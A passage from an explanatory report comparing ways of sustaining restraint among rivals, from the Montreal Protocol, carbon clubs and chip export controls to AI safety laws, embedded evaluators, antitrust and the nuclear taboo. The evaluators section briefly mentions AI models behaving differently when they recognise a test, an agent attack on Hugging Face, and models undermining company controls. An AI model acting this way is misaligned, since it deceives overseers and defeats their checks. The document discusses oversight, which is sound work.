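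UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the treaty's rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. They later had to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but never banned them. A non-member could avoid the import bans by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

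The bans were meant to get countries to join the treaty and to stop CFC factories from moving abroad. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. Some regarded the extra members as a side effect of the effort to keep factories from moving.

The penalty also grew with membership, as in the example with five countries. When few countries belonged, an outsider could still sell its refrigerators to other non-members. By the early 1990s, an outsider would have lost most of the world's rich customers. The treaty reduced the risk of joining early by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

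Trade bans alone did not bring in the largest poor countries. China and India knew about the bans from the start but still had not joined by 1990, when members agreed to set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined, and both did by 1992. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. Since the bans were already in the treaty, China and India probably joined because of the money.

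The bans seem to have mattered more for other countries. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the treaty's ratification dates to estimate whether each ratification hurried or delayed others, and argued that the trade measures promoted full participation. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified later amendments faster while opening up their trade. That fits the idea that countries with more trade to lose are easier to persuade, although governments that favour open trade may also be keener on treaties.

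The money and the bans would have achieved little if replacing CFCs had been ruinously expensive. Barrett thinks the rich countries gained so much from protecting the ozone layer that each would have banned CFCs even if no other country did. On that view, the treaty mainly served to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving.

Patents and scientific articles provide evidence against a common version of this argument, which is that industry had substitutes ready before the negotiations. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted those that mentioned the 14 most promising substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not growing. The treaty raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, measured against similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.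 Patents climbed gradually after governments signed, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

The chemicals were known, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were and how to make them work in existing equipment. Companies could make some cuts easily from the start, for example by recycling CFCs or replacing aerosol sprays with pumps. So the first target, a 50% cut by 1998, looked affordable. Research then made a complete ban affordable too, and governments agreed to that in 1990 and 1992. Dugoua concludes that the treaty made its own later stages cheaper. Barrett's model leaves out this effect because it treats costs as fixed.

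Low expected costs got the rich countries to start, and trade bans protected them from being undercut. Money brought in the biggest poor countries, and research allowed everyone to go further. A treaty that copied only the trade bans would lack the other three factors.

### Tracing the missing CFC-11

Universal membership left no outsiders, but cheating remained a problem. By 2010 all countries reported that they had stopped making CFCs. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 its decline had slowed. According to NOAA (2021), the American atmospheric agency, emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in the years after 2013.

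Two monitoring networks had detected the change at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, so they can estimate emissions from the concentrations they measure. To find the source, they used two stations in eastern Asia that sometimes caught plumes of polluted air. They then used wind records to trace the plumes, mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

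Old insulating foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so the scientists had to rule out those leaks. Emissions of two related chemicals, the raw material for CFC-11 and another that is usually made in the same process, had risen and fallen along with it, which pointed to new production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the Chinese government both investigated on the ground, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*. China then cracked down on producers. By 2019 world emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points, and nobody has located the rest.

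The trade bans could do nothing about this, because the factories were in a member country. Evidence from outsiders worked, and they could collect it without anyone's permission because air crosses borders. Arms inspectors, by contrast, have to enter a rival's bases, which causes suspicion.

### Climate clubs

Carbon dioxide is harder to give up than CFCs, and the Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for staying out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed adding one. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, which each could impose through a tax or a permit market. They would also charge a small, uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

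A penalty is needed because each country keeps only a small share of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. If ten equal countries each consider only their own interests, each will set its carbon price at a tenth of the level that is best for all ten, because nine tenths of the benefit of its cuts goes to the others. Nordhaus estimates that with countries of realistic sizes, the average carbon price would be about 12% of the best level.

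Nordhaus tested the club in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Each region compares its income inside and outside the club, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effect of tariffs. The model searches for a set of members that no region or group of regions would gain by changing. He ran it with four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

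In one example, all other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Result with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Result with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

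A tariff turns the United States' $8.2 billion advantage from staying outside into a $44.1 billion advantage from joining. Most of the change comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on countries still outside, and that gain disappears if everyone joins.

Without tariffs, no region joined at any carbon price. The model also collapsed to no cooperation when Nordhaus started it with Kyoto's original members. These are some of the results with tariffs:

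| Carbon price | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |

The tariffs fail at $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for refusing. In Nordhaus's simplest version, the cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the cut. Raising the price from $25 to $100 quadruples the cut, from 18% of emissions to 72%, so the cost rises about sixteenfold, while the loss from a 5% tariff stays the same. A moderate trade penalty can therefore sustain a moderate limit but not a very demanding one.

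One objection is that outsiders would retaliate. Nordhaus assumes they would not, and proposes changing trade law to forbid it. His figures show that retaliation could change whether the United States joins. If retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion that the country gains from tariffs as a member, it would still do better by joining, losing $1.2 billion instead of $8.6 billion. But if its own tariffs as an outsider also recovered half of the $15.6 billion that the club's tariffs would cost it, it would lose only $0.8 billion outside the club and would not join.

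Nordhaus warned that a club could endanger the open trading system, and presented his results more as an illustration than a plan. A government that wanted tariffs for other reasons could use the climate as an excuse. The scheme is also hard on countries whose industries depend on coal. South Africa joins in only 45% of the versions with tariffs, less often than any other region, and is often worse off than it would be with no club.

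### The European carbon border charge

The European Union has chosen a narrower penalty. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon dioxide released in making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report these emissions since October 2023 and have owed money for them since January 2026. The exemption for anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year covers about 90% of importers but only 1% of the emissions.

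Jones Day's *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (2026) explains that an importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of emissions, at a price that follows the EU's auctions of carbon permits. EU factories still get many permits free, so importers receive a matching discount, which shrinks as the EU phases out free permits. European Business Magazine's *What the EU’s Carbon Border Tax Means for Global Trade* puts the charge at about 2.5% of the full carbon cost in 2026 and 100% in 2034.

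The discount depends on a benchmark for efficient production, so dirty plants pay much more from the start. Suppose a permit costs €80 and the benchmark for a tonne of steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2026 the discount covers 97.5% of the benchmark. These invented figures give the following charges per tonne of steel:

| | Plant that emits 1.5 tonnes | Plant that emits 2.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
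| 2026 | €3 | €83 |
| 2034 | €120 | €200 |
| 2034, if the plant already pays €20 a tonne for carbon at home | €90 | €150 |

The provision in the last row might persuade other governments to price carbon. The EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid, so a foreign government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

It is too early to know how much the charge affects trade, since importers will not buy their first certificates until 2027. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) cites a study of Indian steel exports during the reporting phase. Indian firms about as clean as European ones kept up their sales to the EU and raised prices by 2–3%, while high-emission firms' prices fell by about 9%. OneStop ESG's *CBAM's First Month* (2026) reports that imports dropped in January, but importers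 had good reason to stock up in December.

Carbon pricing has spread since the reporting phase began. The Commission counts 80 schemes in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28% of world emissions, and credits the border charge with encouraging the trend. But the Commission has an interest in that conclusion, and many of the schemes are older than the charge. The best evidence for its claim is that China extended its national carbon market in 2025 from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the EU charge covers, and that Britain, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, Brazil and Türkiye are exploring or introducing border charges of their own.

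Nordhaus expected charges like this one to do little to get countries to join a climate agreement, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so a carbon charge at the border hardly affects its coal-fired power stations. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions. The charge protects European producers from being undercut at home, but does much less to slow outsiders' growth in the rest of the world.

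### The California and Brussels effects

The rules of a large market can sometimes change what companies do elsewhere, without a treaty or a tariff. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because the state had too many buyers to give up. Congress raised the national standard to California's level in 1990. German carmakers, which had already adapted their cars for the American market, supported stricter rules in Europe.

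According to Vogel, the effect depends on a rich market that wants strict rules and on compliance costing little compared with the value of selling there. It also helps if some producers gain from the rule. The German firms wanted Europe to require what they had already learned to make, because their competitors would have to catch up. Such self-interested support is a normal part of how strict standards spread.

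The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar influence of European law in an article of 2012 and later in a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She lists five conditions:

- The market is large.
- Its regulators have the skill and power to enforce rules.
- They want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

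The last condition explains why the carbon border charge is a weak example. A steelmaker can easily sort its output by destination. Designing two engines is more expensive for a carmaker, and a chemical company may be unable to run one factory under two sets of safety rules.

### Laws built on AI companies' promises

Several governments have begun to turn the safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves into legal duties.

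| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
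| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework | Assess and reduce the risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

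These laws close part of the growth gap between careful and careless developers in the same market. Barrett limited his theory to states partly because firms can make contracts that courts enforce. AI companies might break antitrust law if they signed a contract to slow down together, but a statute can require them to slow down.

The American fines are too small to change a large company's plans. Anthropic, with revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The maximum European fine would cost it nearly $2 billion, and losing the right to sell in Europe would cost more, so only the EU has a penalty on the scale Vogel and Bradford have in mind.

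Bradford's single-standard condition holds for some duties but not others. Testing a model before release produces results that apply everywhere, and a company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each country. But it can easily release a model in one place and not another. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe and blamed uncertainty about the rules. A very strict law might therefore keep a product out of Europe without making it safer elsewhere.

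The laws miss several kinds of developer:

- **Companies that earn little.** A developer that gives its models away may fall below a revenue threshold, however widely people use them.
- **Companies that sell elsewhere.** A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers has no European or Californian sales to lose.
- **Military projects.** The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.
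- **People who already have the weights.** No fine can recall a published model.

The laws most easily reach large commercial developers, most of which had already published frameworks. Stricter duties would bind American companies more tightly but would still not cover some of the rivals those companies worry about.

Amodei nevertheless wants Congress to go further and pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily and hopes to formalise it. A law along these lines would cost Anthropic less than a rival that had not prepared, just as strict exhaust limits cost German carmakers less than their rivals. Critics see that advantage as a reason for suspicion,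 but it could also make Anthropic a more dependable supporter of the law.

### Controls on chips

Governments can put the most pressure on developers beyond the reach of these laws by restricting their supplies. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands added limits on equipment the next year. These restrictions resemble nuclear supplier controls, which have mostly delayed weapons programmes instead of stopping them.

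Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the gap between the two countries' totals could be larger or smaller.

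The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in results. Suppose that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows ninefold each year. A developer with 7% of its rival's computing power and equally good methods would then be about fourteen months behind. The best Chinese open models have been about three to eight months behind in general ability, which at that growth rate corresponds to roughly a quarter to a half of the leader's effective computing power. Some Chinese developers also use American chips bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or smuggled.

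Better methods explain part of the difference too. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American rules. It put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. Yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months earlier that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A shortage of chips makes developers look harder for efficient methods, but they would still do more with more chips.

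Efficiency gains also help the side that has plenty of chips. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result, American companies can use it too, and their lead stays the same. But the method also brings everyone, including those behind, closer to building a model above some level of danger.

In the longer run, the controls may strengthen China's chip industry by giving it customers who cannot buy from Nvidia. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a model for users is easier than training a leading one, so this does not mean Huawei has caught up. China was also trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, and nobody knows how much the controls have sped this up.

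Withholding chips is also expensive for those who withhold them. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because, without retaliation, they benefit the country that imposes them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. Nvidia loses sales under an export ban, so it has a strong reason to lobby against one. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the earlier export limits, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

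The controls also don't depend on how careful a developer is. Z.ai signed the Seoul safety commitments, but in January 2025 the United States put it on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping China's military. SpaceX owns both Colossus 2 and xAI, which received a failing grade in the July 2026 safety index. The controls slow Z.ai, which accepted at least a mild limit, but don't slow a careless American company.

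The chip controls may still help restraint in the United States. A shortage of chips in China lengthens American developers' lead, so they can slow down for longer without losing it. Amodei makes a similar argument for keeping the controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

But a Chinese developer cannot get the chips by becoming more careful. Under the Montreal Protocol, even a country that refused to join could avoid the import bans by proving that it obeyed the limits. A similar rule for AI would allow chip sales to any developer that accepted safety limits and let inspectors check them. The American government would probably not agree, because it restricts chips mainly to keep a military advantage, and a chip that trains a carefully tested model can also train a weapon's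 guidance system. Inspections would have to continue after the sale, since a buyer could drop the limits and keep the chips.

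## Restraint that is cheap, matched or expected

Some limits last even though nobody penalises outsiders for refusing them. Outsiders may adopt a limit because following it now means giving up little, rivals may each hold back on condition that the others do, or governments and scientists may come to see breaking the limit as disgraceful. A fast-growing non-adopter strains each kind of restraint differently.

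### How solar power became cheap

Darwin's argument requires restraint to be a disadvantage, and using clean energy was once a large disadvantage. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar farms cost an average of about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. Lithium-ion battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $115 in 2024, according to the research company BloombergNEF.

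The price of solar panels has dropped by roughly a fifth each time the total ever produced has doubled, so early buyers had to pay high prices before panels could become cheap. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000, a German law guaranteed owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, many times the wholesale price of electricity. In 2010 Germany installed about two fifths of the world's new panels, and Chinese factories expanded to supply them. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

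Suppose clean power costs 10 per unit and dirty power costs 5, and the clean price falls by 20% with each doubling of capacity. After four doublings, clean power costs 4.1. If the world starts with one unit of clean capacity, early buyers have to add another 15 units to reach that price, and they pay about 18 more in total than they would have paid for dirty power. Every later unit saves 0.9, so the next 20 units save as much as the early buyers lost. But the savings go to whoever buys those units, including countries that contributed nothing.

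That is unfair to the early buyers, but it is why the method works on non-adopters. China had no Kyoto target, yet it installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2024. A fast-growing economy builds many new power stations, so it can switch to a cheap substitute sooner than a stagnant economy can, and its purchases lower the price further. In this case, growth among non-adopters helps, although it normally undermines restraint.

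Cheap solar power still competes more easily with a coal plant not yet built than with one already running. Where electricity demand is rising quickly, a country may build both. China began construction of about 95 gigawatts of coal plants in 2024, the same year it set its solar record.

### Safety methods that rivals want to copy

The closest equivalent in AI is training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in safety helped to develop the method in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used in its original training. Other developers, including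 those that publish their models' weights, soon did similar training because customers wanted the result.

Filters against dangerous requests are a harder case, because most customers get nothing from them. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its new filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by 24%. A redesigned version a year later added about 1%. A developer that pays to make a safety method cheaper does for its rivals roughly what Germany did for buyers of solar panels. But while cheap solar power attracts buyers who don't care about the climate, a careless rival still needs some reason to add the filters, such as fear of a lawsuit, even if they increase computing needs by only 1%.

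Research cannot keep the disadvantage of pausing small in this way, because a pause gives rivals time, and the faster they are growing, the more they gain from that time.

### Reciprocity

When restraint would put a developer at a real disadvantage, it can hold back on condition that its rivals do too. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated collective action problem. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's last move.

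The payoffs used earlier for two AI companies show when such a threat works. Each company gets 3 a round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while one that races against a restrained rival gets 5. Suppose the probability of another round is always *w*. If both companies always hold back, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*). If one races and its rival responds by racing in every later round, the first company gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good when *w* is at least one half.

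If the rival needs four rounds to notice, the cheat earns 5 in each of them, and *w* has to be at least 84%. If the cheat grows enough during its head start to earn 3 a round even after the rival retaliates, cheating is better whatever the value of *w*. Reciprocity therefore suits rivals that can quickly detect each other's cheating and are growing at similar rates.

If companies promise to pause only after every other developer in the world has held back, a single refusal releases them all. A company could instead make its pause depend only on the few rivals that might overtake it during that time. A developer that rejected the limit but was far behind could then grow without ending the pause, until it came close to catching up.

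### Incident reports and embedded evaluators

Incident reports are the least intrusive way for companies to learn about each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends that developers tell each other about accidents and near misses, so that they can avoid repeating each other's failures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in 2025 to share some safety information, but have published few details of how this works. Companies write their own incident reports, so the reports are least reliable when a company has something to hide.

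External testing is harder to manipulate, but until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught failures like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model might do harm inside the company long before release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model.

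This is true of the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised to admit to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them employee-like access in September 2026. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

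The first evaluators started work inside the companies that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
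|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The risks of building its models | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, using its internal tools |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during its largest run of trial-and-error training | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
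| OpenAI | Transluce | How well its internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Both companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the arrangement.

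OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. If so, this would be an early case of a commitment weakening, two months after it was made.

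Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, social ties to the company and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but reciprocity doesn't require that power. A rival deciding whether to keep holding back needs believable outside reports on Anthropic, and METR has already provided one. Its November report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research caused concern across the field, according to NPR, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. However, Anthropic can dismiss METR, and it has most reason to do so when METR's findings are worst.

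The arrangements are also not yet designed to support matched restraint. OpenAI's evaluators will study whether its models and safeguards behave as they should. But to tell whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace, Anthropic would need to know how much computing power OpenAI was using, and for which training runs. Neither company's evaluators can learn anything about a developer that gives outsiders no access. Satellite images show roughly how large a foreign data centre is, but not what its chips are being used for.

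### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, may forbid the agreement that this inspection would serve. It prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks joint testing or shared research could often survive such scrutiny. A joint pause is riskier, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the practices the law exists to prevent.

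On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to a slowdown. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date the alleged agreement mostly to 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

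According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. In their view, the law allows unilateral restraint, which is most exposed to faster rivals, and forbids the matched restraint that would reduce that exposure.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one before starting work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations together, since both could protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration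 later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The suspicion has a historical basis. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports asking antitrust experts about joint slowdowns. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help.

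The Justice Department can give guidance by reviewing a specific proposal in advance and stating whether it would object. It and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so his objection to an exemption may not extend to guidance. Congress could go further by changing a statute on joint research, which protects qualifying ventures from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but excludes agreements to limit output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary limits in response to a specific danger, under public review.

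Companies might also match each other's restraint without any agreement. Each could publish the conditions under which it would pause, let evaluators report what it does, and decide for itself how to respond to the others. American courts do not normally treat parallel conduct as illegal unless the companies agreed on it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But if the subscribers persuade a court that public endorsements amount to an agreement, even this cautious approach will become risky.

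### The nuclear taboo

Some limits seem to hold without inspection or an agreement. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, but the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders increasingly came to see using these weapons as wrong in itself.

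Tannenwald bases this on what officials said and wrote in successive crises. In 1945 there was little sign of a taboo. By 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was complaining that one had formed and arguing that the United States should try to remove it. During the Vietnam War, officials gave little serious thought to nuclear use, and in the Gulf War of 1991 they treated it as practically out of the question. In Tannenwald's account, protest movements and states without nuclear weapons did much to create the taboo, often against the wishes of American leaders. If so, actors with little military power limited what the strongest one could do.

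These leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Jungle and mountain warfare offered few good targets, the Soviet Union or China might have entered the war, and using the bomb could have encouraged other countries to build one. Historians cannot fully separate these reasons from moral ones using the documents, because a leader who feels no revulsion at the bomb may still fear other people's revulsion.

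In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tried to isolate the moral part with an experiment. They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria, and to choose whether to destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had a 45% chance, about half did.

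A later study by Sagan and Valentino, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), described a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 56% of participants preferred to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. When the bomb would kill two million, about 48% still preferred it.

These results are strong evidence against a taboo among the American public, if a taboo means a prohibition that people do not weigh against other goals. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to deal with allies and generals and consider the next war. Most participants chose conventional weapons when those worked as well as nuclear ones. Many people therefore seem to dislike nuclear use, but would accept it for a large enough military advantage.

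A state can build any number of warheads without breaking this norm, so the growth of other countries' arsenals has not tested it. The norm would face a harder test if a state used a nuclear weapon, won its war and suffered little for it. Russia has made nuclear threats since invading Ukraine in 2022 but has not carried them out.

### The Asilomar pause

Scientists have also stopped work they could have continued. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.

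The pause lasted seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. At first the only penalty was colleagues' disapproval. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made the approach a condition of funding. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. He gave up his post as department head and lost federal grants.

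The rules came under pressure almost immediately, because several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The competition weakened the norm a little, but it survived. One group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had approved it, then destroyed the resulting material. Genentech, a new company that did not depend on NIH money, announced success in 1978 using synthetic genes, which the guidelines restricted less than natural human ones.

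The NIH then relaxed the rules in stages, chiefly because the feared accidents had not happened and laboratory bacteria turned out to survive poorly outside the lab. The pause only had to last until scientists knew more, so a fast-growing outsider had little time to gain from it.

### Edited babies

The norm against heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit, has had to last longer. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019.

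Scientists condemned He Jiankui within hours of the news that he had created gene-edited babies, but the Chinese government imposed most of the punishment. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and also convicted two colleagues. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for more edited babies in 2019, but the health ministry said this would be premature.

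A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable genome editing, and none expressly permitted it. By late 2025 nobody else had publicly reported the birth of an edited child, but the norm was under commercial pressure. That year an American start-up, Preventive, raised $30 million to study embryo editing and promised to establish first whether it was safe. One successful clinic in a permissive country might attract customers from around the world.

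### Where frontier AI stands

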